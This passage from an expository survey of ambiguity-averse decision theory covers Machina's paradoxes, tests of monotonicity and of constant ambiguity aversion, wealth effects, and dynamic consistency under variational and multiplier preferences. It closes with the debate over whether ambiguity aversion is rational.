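That result counts against Choquet expected utility, but variational preferences do not satisfy tail-separability in general. Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido (2011), in *Ambiguity models and the machina paradoxes*, show that Machina's examples also conflict with maxmin expected utility, variational preferences, the smooth model and α-maxmin, which gives weight α to the lowest expected utility and 1−α to the highest. For the reflection example, we can trace the conflict to uncertainty aversion. Let r be the chance of ball 2 and s the chance of ball 3, and assume that the person only considers distributions that give each half of the urn its announced chance of ½. The expected utilities are:

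- B: ¼ + s
- C: ¼ + r
- A and D: ¼ + ½r + ½s

Under every such distribution, A has the same expected utility as an even mixture of B and C, so she must find A as good as that mixture. By symmetry, B ∼ C. Uncertainty aversion then requires A to be at least as good as B, and D at least as good as C. (If the middle prize has a different utility, the argument still holds with different weights in the mixture.) The argument doesn't use weak certainty independence, so weakening that axiom would not accommodate her choices. No uncertainty averse preference that respects the known odds allows her to prefer B to A and C to D. In this symmetric problem, α-maxmin can produce her choices only if α is below ½, but then she would also prefer unknown odds in Ellsberg's two-urn problem.

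The opposite pattern, preferring A and D, is compatible with variational preferences. For example, with the cost 2(r−¼)² + 2(s−¼)², A and D are each worth 0.4375, while B and C are each worth 0.375. Both patterns violate tail-separability, so the figure of over 70% is not the share of people who violate uncertainty aversion.

Someone averse to ambiguity might like B because half of the balls pay $4,000 for sure and all the ambiguity is in the other half, whereas A exposes her to unknown odds in both halves. Siniscalchi (2008), in *Machina's Reflection Example and VEU Preferences*, analyzes the example with vector expected utility, which need not satisfy Schmeidler's axiom. Suppose a person starts from expected utility with all four numbers equally likely and, for each half of the urn, subtracts a quarter of the gap between its two utilities, but never more than ⅛. Then A is worth ½ − ⅛ −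 ⅛ = 0.25 and B is worth ½ − ⅛ = 0.375, so she prefers B and, likewise, C. She never values an act above its expected utility at equal odds, which makes her ambiguity averse by Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition. Fabbri and colleagues also give up convex upper contour sets, partly to avoid Machina's paradoxes.

Each of the four acts yields the utilities 0, ½, ½ and 1 in some order, so multiplier preferences over the four numbers with equal reference probabilities predict indifference among all four acts.

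In a later example, from 2014, Machina asked whether people would rather face unknown odds about the higher or the lower of three prizes. *Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes Comment* reports an experiment on it. An urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green shows what the theories predict. One act yields utility 1 for red, 0 for blue and ½ for green, and another yields 0 for red, ½ for blue and 1 for green. Both have an expected utility of ⅔ − ½b, where b is the chance of blue, so any criterion that depends only on these expected utilities implies indifference between them. The subjects in the experiment were not indifferent, although on average they leaned the opposite way from what Machina had suggested.

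### Is monotonicity safe?

Every representation theorem so far assumes monotonicity, the axiom that a person weakly prefers one act to another if she weakly prefers its consequence in every state. Hardly anyone would object to this when the consequences are sums of money. But when they are lotteries, the axiom implies that a person's ranking of two lotteries in one state cannot depend on what she would have received in another.

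That makes it vulnerable to a version of the Allais paradox. Suppose a ball comes from an urn of unknown composition, and L is a lottery with an 80% chance of $70. In the first choice, a person can take $50 for sure, or a bet that gives her L if the ball is red and $50 if it is black. In the second, she picks either $50 or L before the draw, and gets what she picked if the ball is red and nothing if it is black. She might take the sure $50 in the first choice and L in the second. By monotonicity, the first choice means she strictly prefers $50 to L, so picking L in the second is a mistake.

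Schneider and Schonger's *An experimental test of the Anscombe-Aumann Monotonicity axiom* adapted the Allais paradox in this way. One study used American online workers and a natural source of uncertainty, and another used European students and an Ellsberg urn. In both, the most common pattern of choices violated monotonicity. A further study in the published version suggests that the violations come from the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to a sure prize.

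If the certainty effect is the cause, the problem begins with known odds, not ambiguity. But relaxing risk independence is not enough to solve it. Laeven and Stadje's rank-dependent criterion still values each state's lottery separately, so it is monotone and cannot produce the pattern.

The hedging experiments contain similar evidence. One of Dominiak and Schnedler's tickets gave a bet on heads if the ball from the unknown urn was yellow. If the ball was white, it gave the sure amount that the subject had said this bet was worth. Monotonicity implies that this ticket is exactly as good as the bet on heads, yet 37% of subjects valued it less. These subjects also tended to dislike the coin ticket, although the correlation was weak. Dominiak and Schnedler tentatively suggest that both results come from a dislike of complexity.

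Monet and Vergopoulos describe a stricter test, which Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets published in 2021. Subjects chose between a bet on a coin and a matching bet on the coin and the ball that paid slightly more. About a third refused the matching bet. Indifference cannot explain this, because the matching bet gives the same even chance of a larger prize whatever the color of the ball. A person who reads the table by rows has a reason to refuse. Whichever side the coin lands on, the matching bet leaves her with a bet on one color at unknown odds, and a slightly larger prize may not make up for that. On this reading, her choice violates monotonicity across colors but satisfies it across the two sides of the coin.

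## Does ambiguity aversion change as people become better off?

Weak certainty independence implies that adding the same utility in every state leaves a person's discount for ambiguity unchanged. Variational preferences also imply that when the stakes double, the discount can't fall as a share of the stakes.

### Shifting utility without measuring it

Baillon and Placido (2019) tested both predictions in *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*. Adding utility to an act normally requires knowing u. They avoided this by fixing the prize at €30 and varying the chance of winning it. If €30 has utility 1 and €0 has utility 0, a known chance t of winning has utility t, whatever the shape of u. An extra ¼ chance of winning in every state therefore adds ¼ to utility in every state.

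Each urn contained the same ten yellow or green balls in an unknown proportion, with at least one of each color. The experimenters added known numbers of red, black and blue balls. If s is the number of yellow balls, the chances of winning were as follows:

| Balls added | Winning colors | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yellow | s/10 |
| 5 red, 5 black | Yellow | s/20 |
| 5 red, 5 black | Yellow or red | s/20 + ¼ |
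| 5 red, 5 black | Yellow, red or black | s/20 + ½ |
| 5 red, 5 black, 10 blue | Yellow, red or black | (s + 10)/30 |
| 5 red, 5 black, 40 blue | Yellow, red or black | (s + 10)/60 |

Six more bets replaced yellow with green. Subjects compared each bet with a list of lotteries that paid €30 with known chances. The chance at which a subject switched is her probability equivalent for the bet, and it equals the value of I at the bet's utility profile. Under weak certainty independence, adding red as a winning color raises the probability equivalent by exactly ¼. If it rises by more, the subject's absolute ambiguity aversion is decreasing. If halving the chance of winning in every state cuts the probability equivalent by more than half, her relative ambiguity aversion is decreasing.

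The experimenters recruited 78 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam and dropped eight who had chosen clearly inferior options at least three times. They paid participants for only one choice per session. To discourage hedging across questions, they had a participant pick the sealed envelope containing that choice before anyone answered.

On average, all four tests of absolute aversion and all six of relative aversion pointed to decreasing aversion. Probability equivalents rose by 0.02 to 0.04 more than weak certainty independence allows. The discounts for ambiguity were similarly small. The published averages imply that subjects valued the bet on yellow or green alone, from the urn with 20 balls, about 0.04 below its average chance of winning. This discount fell to about 0.015 when the chance of winning rose by ¼, and to about 0.01 when it rose by ½.

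Baillon and Placido also classified each subject, counting aversion as constant if the average deviation was within 5%.

| | Decreasing | Constant | Increasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute aversion, all 70 subjects | 31 | 29 | 10 |
| Absolute aversion, 29 ambiguity-averse subjects | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Relative aversion, all 70 subjects | 34 | 26 | 10 |
| Relative aversion, 29 ambiguity-averse subjects | 15 | 9 | 5 |

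Across all subjects, 41% had constant absolute aversion, 44% had decreasing absolute aversion and 49% had decreasing relative aversion. Fabbri and colleagues summarize these figures as roughly 40%, 40% and almost half. The figures include 35 subjects who were neutral toward ambiguity and six who sought it. Among those who were averse, 52% had decreasing absolute aversion and 34% had constant absolute aversion.

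Variational preferences require constant absolute ambiguity aversion and constant or increasing relative ambiguity aversion. Only 23 of the 70 subjects showed this combination, including 7 of the 29 who were ambiguity averse. The most common pattern, shown by 25 subjects, was decreasing absolute and relative aversion.

### Distorted odds as an alternative explanation

The test assumes that a known chance t has utility t, which is true only if people follow expected utility when they know the odds. In choices among ordinary lotteries, the same subjects tended to overweight small chances and underweight large ones. This weighting alone can look like decreasing ambiguity aversion.

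Suppose someone is neutral toward ambiguity, thinks every number of yellow balls from one to nine is equally likely, and distorts known chances with Drazen Prelec's weighting function, ψ(t) = exp(−(−ln t)^0.59). The exponent is one of Baillon and Placido's estimates for their subjects. The function is concave for small chances, so spreading the chance of winning between 0.05 and 0.45 lowers the bet's value. It is convex for large chances, so the same spread between 0.55 and 0.95 raises the value. Her probability equivalents are therefore 0.241 and 0.769 instead of 0.25 and 0.75. They differ by 0.528 instead of 0.5, and the excess of 0.028 is about the average deviation in the experiment. When the chance rises by only ¼, the distortion accounts for about half of the average deviation.

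Baillon and Placido acknowledge that distorted odds might explain the averages, and they put more weight on the individual results. They calculate that even strong distortions would not change the tests of absolute aversion by more than 5%, which is why they chose that margin. For relative aversion, they left out the comparisons most sensitive to distortion. Random error might also explain some of the individual results. If errors are equally likely in both directions, and all ten subjects who showed increasing absolute aversion did so by error, then around ten of the 31 who showed decreasing aversion probably did too. That would still leave about 20 people whose choices conflict with weak certainty independence.

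The evidence comes from a single experiment with 70 participants, one prize and one kind of urn. Baillon and Placido also offered bets on whether the Dutch stock index would rise, but on average subjects were neutral toward that uncertainty, so the tests did not apply. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues knew of no other experiment on the question in 2019, and *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) still cites this one as the most direct evidence.

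### A cost that rises with expected utility

Xue replaces weak certainty independence with an axiom that allows aversion to fall, but not to rise. Suppose a decision maker finds αf + (1−α)x at least as good as αz + (1−α)x, where x and z are constant acts. She must still do so if a better constant act y replaces x. (If f is constant too, y may also be worse than x, which gives risk independence.) For the functional I, the axiom means that

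I(a + k) ≥ I(a) + k for every k ≥ 0.

With uncertainty aversion, the other basic axioms and unbounded utility, Xue obtains the formula

V(f) = min over p of { E_p(a) + c(E_p(a), p) },

where a is the profile of f and c never falls as expected utility rises. The earlier function G explains where this cost comes from. G(t, p) is the highest value the decision maker can reach with expected utility t under p. If a profile b has expected utility t, then b + k has expected utility t + k and is worth at least k more than b. So G(t + k, p) ≥ G(t, p) + k. If we write G(t, p) as t + c(t, p), this inequality says that c cannot fall as t rises.

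The smooth model with a logarithmic φ and possible chances of red of 0.2 and 0.8 illustrates the effect, although its utility has a lower bound. The bet (1, 0) is worth 0.40, and the minimizing chance of red is 0.32, with a penalty of 0.08. If utility rises by 1 in both states, the penalty for that same chance rises to 0.33. The minimum therefore moves to a more favorable chance of 0.44, with a penalty of only 0.03, and the bet is worth 1.47.

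Xue proves that two other formulas describe the same preferences. In one, the decision maker has a set B of best guesses and takes the lowest expected utility over distributions within a certain distance of B. That distance shrinks as utility rises equally in every state. In the other, she takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utility over a set C that includes B, and the weight on the lowest falls as she becomes better off. B contains the distributions that have zero cost at every utility level, and C contains those with a finite cost at some level. If B and C are equal, the preference is maxmin expected utility.

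Decreasing relative aversion is incompatible with a concave I but compatible with uncertainty aversion, which requires only that I be quasiconcave. An example is the smooth model above with φ(x) = x + ln x. Because φ is concave, the decision maker likes to hedge. She values (1, 0) at 0.429, which is 0.071 below its expected utility at even odds. This discount falls to 0.012 for (2, 1). For (2, 0) it is 0.108, or 11% of expected utility, compared with 14% for (1, 0). Her aversion therefore decreases in both absolute and relative terms, like that of the largest group in the experiment. That group's choices count against weak certainty independence, but they do not refute uncertainty aversion.

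### Costs that depend on the act

Fabbri and colleagues keep Xue's condition on constant acts but drop uncertainty aversion. Their formula is

V(f) = max over c in C_f of min over p of { E_p(a) + c(p) }.

C_f is a set of cost functions that depends on the act f. If f is at least as good as g in every state, C_f contains every cost function in C_g, so the optimistic self, who chooses the cost function, has at least as many options under f as under g.

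The formula follows from the earlier argument for translation-invariant preferences that need not be uncertainty averse, where every profile b contributed the cost function I(b) − E_p(b). Here only profiles that are no better than a in any state contribute, because the weaker axiom doesn't limit how far a profile's value can drop when utility falls. Raising a allows more of these profiles, and therefore more cost functions.

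Fabbri and colleagues give the example of a person who can influence the odds through effort, but does so only if the act would then be at least as good as an outside option. Suppose there are two equally likely states, effort can raise the chance of either one to 0.7, and the outside option has utility 1. She fears that her model is wrong, so she uses multiplier preferences with θ = 1. For a bet with profile (1, 0), effort would raise expected utility only to 0.7, so she makes no effort and values the bet at 0.38. For (2, 1), effort is worthwhile, and she values the bet at 1.58. The mirror images (0, 1) and (1, 2) have the same values as the originals. She values an even mixture of the two worse bets at 0.5, more than either bet alone, but an even mixture of the two better bets at 1.5, less than either alone. She therefore likes to hedge when she is badly off and dislikes it when she is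 well off, which uncertainty aversion rules out.

For decreasing relative aversion, Fabbri and colleagues use a set of confidence functions in the same way:

V(f) = max over κ in D_f of min over p of { E_p(a)/κ(p) }.

Here the worst consequence has utility 0, and D_f grows as f improves. People with such preferences can end up betting against each other even if they share the same beliefs, because they may prefer uncertainty to full insurance.

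None of these formulas explains why a person's discount falls. She may perceive less ambiguity when she is better off, or she may mind it less. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) develops a version of the smooth model in which either can change with the certainty equivalent of the act. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* combines perceived ambiguity and the attitude toward it in a capacity that depends on the certainty equivalent.

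### More money instead of more utility

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study wealth effects by adding the same amount of money to every prize. They compare the person's preferences before and after the increase in the same way we compared Carla and David.

One person can be more ambiguity averse than another in this sense only if both rank all lotteries the same way. So if a person's ambiguity aversion consistently rises, falls or stays constant as she gets wealthier, extra wealth cannot change how she ranks lotteries. She must therefore have constant absolute risk aversion, which means her utility of money v is linear or exponential. The classification does not apply to someone whose utility is the square root or the logarithm of her wealth.

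Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues considered a weaker comparison, based only on bets with two prizes, which allows any attitude to risk. But under this comparison, two people with maxmin expected utility could count as equally averse even if one had a strictly larger set of distributions. In an earlier draft, they described ambiguity attitudes by the properties of I and showed that, for a large class of preferences, attitudes to risk and ambiguity reinforce each other, so that if aversion to both decreases, aversion to uncertainty as a whole does too.

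If v is linear, adding money is the same as adding utility, so variational preferences have constant ambiguity aversion. Suppose instead that v(x) = −e^(−ρx) with ρ > 0. Adding wealth w multiplies utility in every state by e^(−ρw), which moves it toward zero, the upper limit of utility. Since I is concave, an uncertain act gains at least as much from this as a constant act of the same value. So a risk-averse person with exponential utility and variational preferences becomes less averse to ambiguity as she gets richer, unless she has maxmin preferences, in which case her aversion is constant.

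For example, suppose a person has multiplier preferences with ρ = 0.01 and θ = 0.5, and is offered a $100 bet on an urn whose reference probability is ½. The table shows what the bet is worth to her in dollars, beyond the money she already has.

| Extra wealth | Known even odds | Unknown odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $37.99 | $25.13 | $12.86 |
| $100 | $37.99 | $32.80 | $5.19 |
| $200 | $37.99 | $36.03 | $1.96 |
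| $300 | $37.99 | $37.27 | $0.72 |

As she gets richer, her attitude to known odds never changes, but her discount for ambiguity almost disappears. This affects how much she invests in risky assets. Under expected utility, someone with exponential utility who holds both a safe and a risky asset puts the same number of dollars into the risky one however rich she is. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that with multiplier preferences, the amount can rise with her wealth but never fall. An economist who sees it rise therefore can't conclude that the investor's risk aversion has declined.

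Macroeconomists more often assume constant relative risk aversion, under which multiplying all payoffs by the same factor never changes the ranking of lotteries. With logarithmic utility, doubling all payoffs adds ln 2 to utility in every state. An investor with multiplier preferences then has the same relative ambiguity aversion at every level of wealth, and invests the same share of her wealth in the uncertain asset. With power utility, doubling all payoffs multiplies utility in every state by the same factor. The results of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues imply that relative ambiguity aversion then falls with wealth if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is above 1, and rises if it is below 1. So changing this coefficient also changes how fear of misspecification responds to economic growth, even if θ stays the same.

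Baillon and Placido reclassified their subjects by wealth effects. Fifty of the 70 had approximately constant absolute risk aversion, and 22 of these were risk averse. Among the 22, ambiguity aversion increased with wealth for ten, stayed constant for nine and decreased for three. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that increasing aversion would rule out variational preferences for a risk-averse person. But the experimenters inferred these wealth effects from the tests of relative aversion and did not give anyone more money. Those tests moved utilities toward that of the worst prize, whereas extra wealth moves a risk-averse person's exponential utilities toward their upper limit. Without further assumptions, we can't infer the effect of one change from the other.

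### Is constant aversion a good approximation?

Baillon and Placido found that when the chance of winning rose by ½, constant aversion predicted most subjects' probability equivalents reasonably well, allowing for errors of up to 10%. But the average probability equivalent after the shift was about 0.74, so a 10% error is about 0.07, which is more than the entire ambiguity discount before the shift. Expected utility with equal chances for yellow and green would have predicted the average to within 2%. Constant aversion therefore approximates the value of these bets well, but it doesn't predict that the discount fell by more than half.

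Weak certainty independence does little harm when utility varies little, as in a choice among a few similar bets, because the discount won't change much. The axiom is less suitable for studying how caution changes as people become better off, because it assumes that caution stays the same. Baillon and Placido list several models of saving and prevention in which decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion is crucial. They also cite work by Stefan Trautmann and Peter Wakker showing that ambiguity attitudes change between gains and losses, so the axiom is doubtful for choices that involve both.

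Relaxing the axiom makes the cost function harder to determine from choices. With variational preferences and unbounded utility, a person's choices determine a single cost function. But Fabbri and colleagues note that in their model, many different families of cost functions may represent the same preferences. Xue's cost function has an additional argument, so estimating it requires observing choices at several levels of utility. An economist who only needs ambiguity aversion to decline with wealth can avoid both problems by combining variational preferences with a risk-averse exponential utility.

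## What the axioms imply for choices made over time

The axioms so far concern a single choice, after which the decision maker learns the state and receives her prize. But most decisions come in stages. A saver decides how much to spend this year, sees what happens to her income, and decides again. A plan that specifies what she will do after each piece of news determines a consequence in every state, so it is an act. The axioms therefore apply to her ranking of plans, but they do not guarantee that she will carry out the plan she ranked highest once the news arrives.

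### A plan reversed by news

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green to illustrate the problem. The person with maxmin expected utility described earlier thinks that any number of the 60 could be blue. After the draw, she will learn whether the ball is green. If it is, she wins a prize with utility 1. If not, she chooses between a bet on red and a bet on blue for the same prize.

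| Plan if the ball is not green | Winning colors | Value before the news | Value if the ball is not green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | Red, green | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Bet on blue | Blue, green | ⅔ | 0 |

Before the news, she plans to bet on blue because "blue or green" wins on exactly 60 balls. Suppose she then learns that the ball is not green and updates each of her distributions by Bayes' rule. The chance of red now ranges from ⅓, if there are 60 blue balls, to 1, if there are none. She switches to red because the bet on blue may have no chance of winning, and green no longer hedges her uncertainty about blue.

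Her choices violate dynamic consistency. This axiom applies to two plans that agree up to and including today. If she will find the first at least as good tomorrow whatever she learns, she must find it at least as good today. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) also requires today's preference to be strict if she will strictly prefer the first plan after some news that she doesn't treat as impossible. In the example, she finds betting on red at least as good after either piece of news, but she prefers the other plan beforehand.

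Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, traces the conflict to the sure-thing principle. Consequentialism requires that a person's choice after receiving news depend only on what can still happen. Suppose she is both consequentialist and dynamically consistent. If two plans differ only on an event she may learn about, her initial ranking of them cannot depend on what they yield outside that event. If this holds for every event, she satisfies the sure-thing principle. Strzalecki's theorem on multiplier preferences then implies that if her preferences are variational and there are at least three disjoint nonnull events, they must be multiplier preferences or expected utility.

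Other variational preferences can be dynamically consistent if we fix in advance what she may learn and when. One way to ensure this is to evaluate plans recursively, starting from the last period:

value today = utility today + β I(value tomorrow).

Here β is a discount factor, and I is the certainty equivalent functional applied to the values that tomorrow's news could produce. Since I is monotone, a plan that is at least as good as another whatever the news is can't have a lower value today.

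### Linking today's cost to tomorrow's

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, ask which cost functions allow this. Let G stand for a piece of news, q(G) for its chance under q, and q_G for the distribution that Bayes' rule gives after G. The decision maker uses the cost function c today and c_G after G. If utility is unbounded and she considers every state possible, dynamic consistency holds exactly when, for every q,

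c(q) = β Σ q(G)c_G(q_G) + γ(q),

where γ(q) is the lowest cost c(p) of any distribution p that gives each piece of news the same chance as q.

In the game against Nature, this means that Nature must face the same total cost whether it chooses q at the start or in two steps, so it cannot gain by revising its choice after the news. If it chooses q at the start, the cost is c(q). In the two-step route, it first chooses the lowest-cost distribution that gives the news the same chances as q, then waits for the news and incurs a further cost to change the remaining chances to q_G.

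To see why this produces a recursion, suppose that β = 1 and all utility comes at the end. Write a for the utility profile of a plan. The total that Nature minimizes is then

Σ q(G){expected utility of a under q_G + c_G(q_G)} + γ(q).

The expression in braces can be minimized separately for each piece of news G, which gives the plan's value after G. The only remaining minimization is over the probabilities of the different pieces of news.

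For maxmin expected utility, all costs are zero or infinite, and the condition becomes what Epstein and Schneider call rectangularity. If the set of distributions contains p and q, it must also contain the distribution that takes the chances of each piece of news from p and the chances after the news from q. The set in the urn example is not rectangular. One of its distributions gives "not green" a chance of ⅓, and another gives red a chance of ⅓ if the ball is not green. Combining them gives red a chance of 1/9, although she knows red's chance is ⅓.

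Epstein and Schneider show that any set can be enlarged to a smallest rectangular one. Here, the enlarged set allows chances of red from 1/9 to 1. She then values "blue or green" at 0 and "red or green" at ⅓, so she plans to bet on red from the start. Her choices are now consistent, but she no longer makes Ellsberg's typical choices, and she ignores what the experimenter told her about red. If the news were instead whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular.

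Multiplier preferences satisfy the condition because relative entropy obeys a chain rule:

R(p, q) = relative entropy of the chances of news + Σ p(G)R(p_G, q_G).

The second term is the expected relative entropy remaining after the news. With discounting, Maccheroni and colleagues divide θ by β each period so that the factor β in their condition cancels.

The relative Gini index has a similar decomposition, but its weights are p(G)²/q(G) instead of p(G), so the condition fails. Someone who applies mean–variance preferences afresh at each date may therefore abandon her plans. She can still use the Gini index consistently if she applies it only to the next piece of news and works backward. Any cost function for the next step produces consistent preferences when used this way.

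### Deriving translation invariance from time

Maccheroni and colleagues assume weak certainty independence at every date. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* derives translation invariance from other axioms instead. Each period brings a draw from a new urn, and a plan specifies consumption after every sequence of draws. The axioms are:

- **Weak order, continuity and nontriviality**, much as in the one-shot theorem.
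- **Independence** for plans without uncertainty.
- **Time separability**: without uncertainty, trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on later consumption.
- **Stationarity**: delaying two plans by a period, and putting the same sure consumption in front of both, does not change their ranking. The delay also applies to the draws.
- **State-independent dynamic consistency**: if two plans agree today and she finds the first at least as good given each possible first draw, she finds it at least as good overall. She uses the same ranking throughout, since a draw from one urn reveals nothing about the next.
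- **Monotonicity**: she finds one plan at least as good as another if it gives a stream of consumption at least as good after every sequence of draws.

Together these axioms imply that she adds up discounted utility along each sequence of draws and applies a certainty equivalent functional I to the resulting profile. Suppose β = ½. One plan gives utility ½ today, followed by a plan with profile a. Another gives utility 0 today, followed by a plan with profile a + 1. Both yield ½ + ½a after every sequence of draws, so she is indifferent between them by monotonicity.

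By stationarity, we can replace each continuation with an equally good sure stream. The first plan is therefore worth ½ + ½I(a) and the second ½I(a + 1), which implies I(a + 1) = I(a) + 1. The same argument works for any constant. If the constant is too large to offset with one period's consumption, we put more sure periods in front, which shrinks the constant's discounted value.

If the decision maker is also uncertainty averse, her preferences must be variational, both when she evaluates whole plans and when she works one step at a time. This holds even if utility is bounded, and also when she learns, though the cost functions may then depend on earlier draws.

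The earlier smooth model with a logarithmic φ is an example of what this excludes. It values (1, 0) at 0.40 and (2, 1) at 1.47. Under the recursive formula, utility ½ today followed by (1, 0) is then worth 0.70, while utility 0 today followed by (2, 1) is worth 0.73, even though the two plans give the same discounted utility whichever color comes up. An economist who wants ambiguity aversion to fall as utility rises must therefore relax monotonicity or one of the axioms behind the recursion. The experimental evidence for decreasing aversion thus also counts against this combination of axioms.

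### Learning early or late

A person can satisfy all these axioms and still care about when she learns something, even if she can't act on it. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion* (Strzalecki, 2013) studies a bet that pays the day after tomorrow. The draw takes place tomorrow in one plan and on the day of payment in the other. She faces a new urn each day and considers the urns equally ambiguous, so the plans differ only in when she learns the result.

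Let a be the utility profile of the bet and k her sure utility tomorrow. Leaving out today's utility, the recursive formula gives

- early draw: βI(k + βa)
- late draw: β(k + βI(a)).

These are always equal if I is translation invariant and positively homogeneous, as it is for maxmin expected utility. Strzalecki proves that, among uncertainty averse preferences that use the same I every period, only maxmin preferences (which include expected utility) are always indifferent to timing. The table gives values for the bet (1, 0) with β = 0.9. The maxmin person considers chances of red from 0.4 to 0.6, the quadratic person has the cost function 2(p−½)², and the third person uses the logarithmic model above.

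| Preferences | k = 0: early | k = 0: late | k = 1: early | k = 1: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0.324 | 0.324 | 1.224 | 1.224 |
| Quadratic cost | 0.314 | 0.304 | 1.214 | 1.204 |
| Logarithmic φ | 0.324 | 0.324 | 1.282 | 1.224 |

The quadratic person prefers the early draw because the prize is still a day away when she faces the uncertainty. Discounting makes the stakes smaller, and her ambiguity discount shrinks by a larger proportion than the stakes do. For this reason, all variational preferences weakly favor early resolution. With the logarithm, changing the stakes has no such effect, but tomorrow's sure utility makes the person less averse to the ambiguity if the draw takes place tomorrow. Some other smooth preferences favor early resolution in some choices and late resolution in others.

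The same models imply different preferences between a separate draw for each payoff and a single draw that determines them all. Suppose β = 1 and a bet pays on two days. The quadratic person values two separate draws at 0.375 each, or 0.75 in total, but values a single draw that determines both payoffs at 0.5. The maxmin person values either arrangement at 0.8.

These results complicate the use of such models in finance. An economist who lowers θ to make investors more ambiguity averse also changes their taste for early information, and either change could explain the asset prices she is studying. Strzalecki shows that multiplier preferences with a fixed θ can be rewritten as a model without ambiguity aversion in which people care about when they receive information.

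But this depends on keeping θ fixed. In Maccheroni and colleagues' version, where θ grows by the factor 1/β each period, today's value is the earlier exponential formula applied to total discounted utility. If the reference distribution gives the bet the same odds on either day, she is indifferent to timing. In this version, though, her ambiguity aversion declines as time passes.

### Is ambiguity aversion irrational?

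In the published version of *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that a person who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behavior that most economists would consider absurd. They call a choice rational if she would stand by it after seeing it analyzed, and they believe an analysis of what happens when information arrives would embarrass her.

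The person who plans to bet on blue and then switches to red may not foresee the switch. In that case, she may pay a small fee for the chance to follow her plan, even though she could have had the bet on "red or green" for free. She then ends up with "red or green" minus the fee, which is worse in every state than the free bet. Siniscalchi agrees that this is irrational.

If she does foresee the switch, she would rather not learn whether the ball is green. If she doesn't learn this, she can bet on "blue or green", which is worth ⅔ to her. If she does, she will end up with "red or green", which is worth ⅓. She would therefore give up almost ⅓ in utility to avoid free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare her to a statistician who refuses to look at the data.

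Siniscalchi replies that she values commitment and does not dislike information. If she could bind herself to a plan in advance, she could always ignore the news, so it would never make her worse off. To separate the two effects, he changes the example so that without the news she can bet only on "red or green", worth ⅓, or on blue alone, worth 0. With the news and the power to commit, she could bet on blue if the ball is not green and still win if it is green. This plan is worth ⅔, so the information is worth ⅓ to her. Without commitment she will switch to red, and the gain disappears.

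Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipate the comparison with a smoker who throws away her cigarettes. They object that a craving is a fact about the smoker's body, whereas a person can revise her model of uncertainty if she dislikes the choices it leads to. Siniscalchi answers that we should study the preferences she has after such reflection. If reflection doesn't change her preferences, calling them irrational expresses the critic's own taste for dynamic consistency.

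She could instead keep to her plan and give up consequentialism. Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* develops updating rules that do this for variational and smooth preferences. With maxmin expected utility, she discards the distributions that would make her abandon the plan. Here she could discard those that give blue a chance below 1/6, and would then be willing to bet on blue.

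Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that sunk costs then affect her choices. Suppose she wins on green only if she has paid a cost S beforehand. She pays if S is below ⅓, and then bets on blue if the ball is not green. If S is higher, she doesn't pay, and bets on red. Once she knows the ball is not green, she faces the same two bets whether or not she paid, apart from a cost she can no longer recover. Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings about giving up consequentialism, but points out that this approach is meant to let past choices matter.

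Everyone in this exchange accepts that, as Siniscalchi puts it, a theory can have any two of dynamic consistency, consequentialism and full freedom in modeling ambiguity attitudes, but not all three. Dynamic variational preferences keep the first two by limiting the third. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this an evasion, because learning that a ball is not green is an ordinary event, and a theory of rational choice should specify what to do next.

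They also have an explanation for Ellsberg's choices. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can manipulate them, so wariness is sensible, and people carry this habit into experiments where it serves no purpose. Some of Ellsberg's respondents kept their choices after reconsidering them, which is some evidence that the choices were not a simple mistake. But these respondents were reflecting on one-shot bets, and might have felt differently about paying to avoid information.

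Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that existing theories fail to show why Ellsberg's choices are a rational response to ambiguity. But he does not think the problems with updating prove that ambiguity aversion is irrational. If it is rational, these problems may be real difficulties that people have to live with.

His own proposal starts from Bewley's unanimity rule, applied to a set of reasonable distributions, and the person updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. The resulting ranking is dynamically consistent but incomplete. Often no act is best under it, so she needs a further principle of robust choice.

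He illustrates it with a version of Pascal's wager. Each of m rival gods rewards only its own followers. A faith yields utility 9 if its god exists, −11 if another does, and −1 if none does. A secular life yields −10 if some god exists and 0 otherwise. Each faith looks attractive on its own, and the evidence favors none of them. But choosing among them at random yields −11 + 20/m if a god exists. With more than 20 faiths this is below −10, so a secular life is better than a random choice under every distribution. Nehring concludes that she has no sound reason to choose any particular faith. This argument would not apply if only one faith were available, so whether she should choose that faith can depend on the other options. His account therefore gives up a different standard requirement of rationality, that adding or removing other options should not change which of two acts she chooses.
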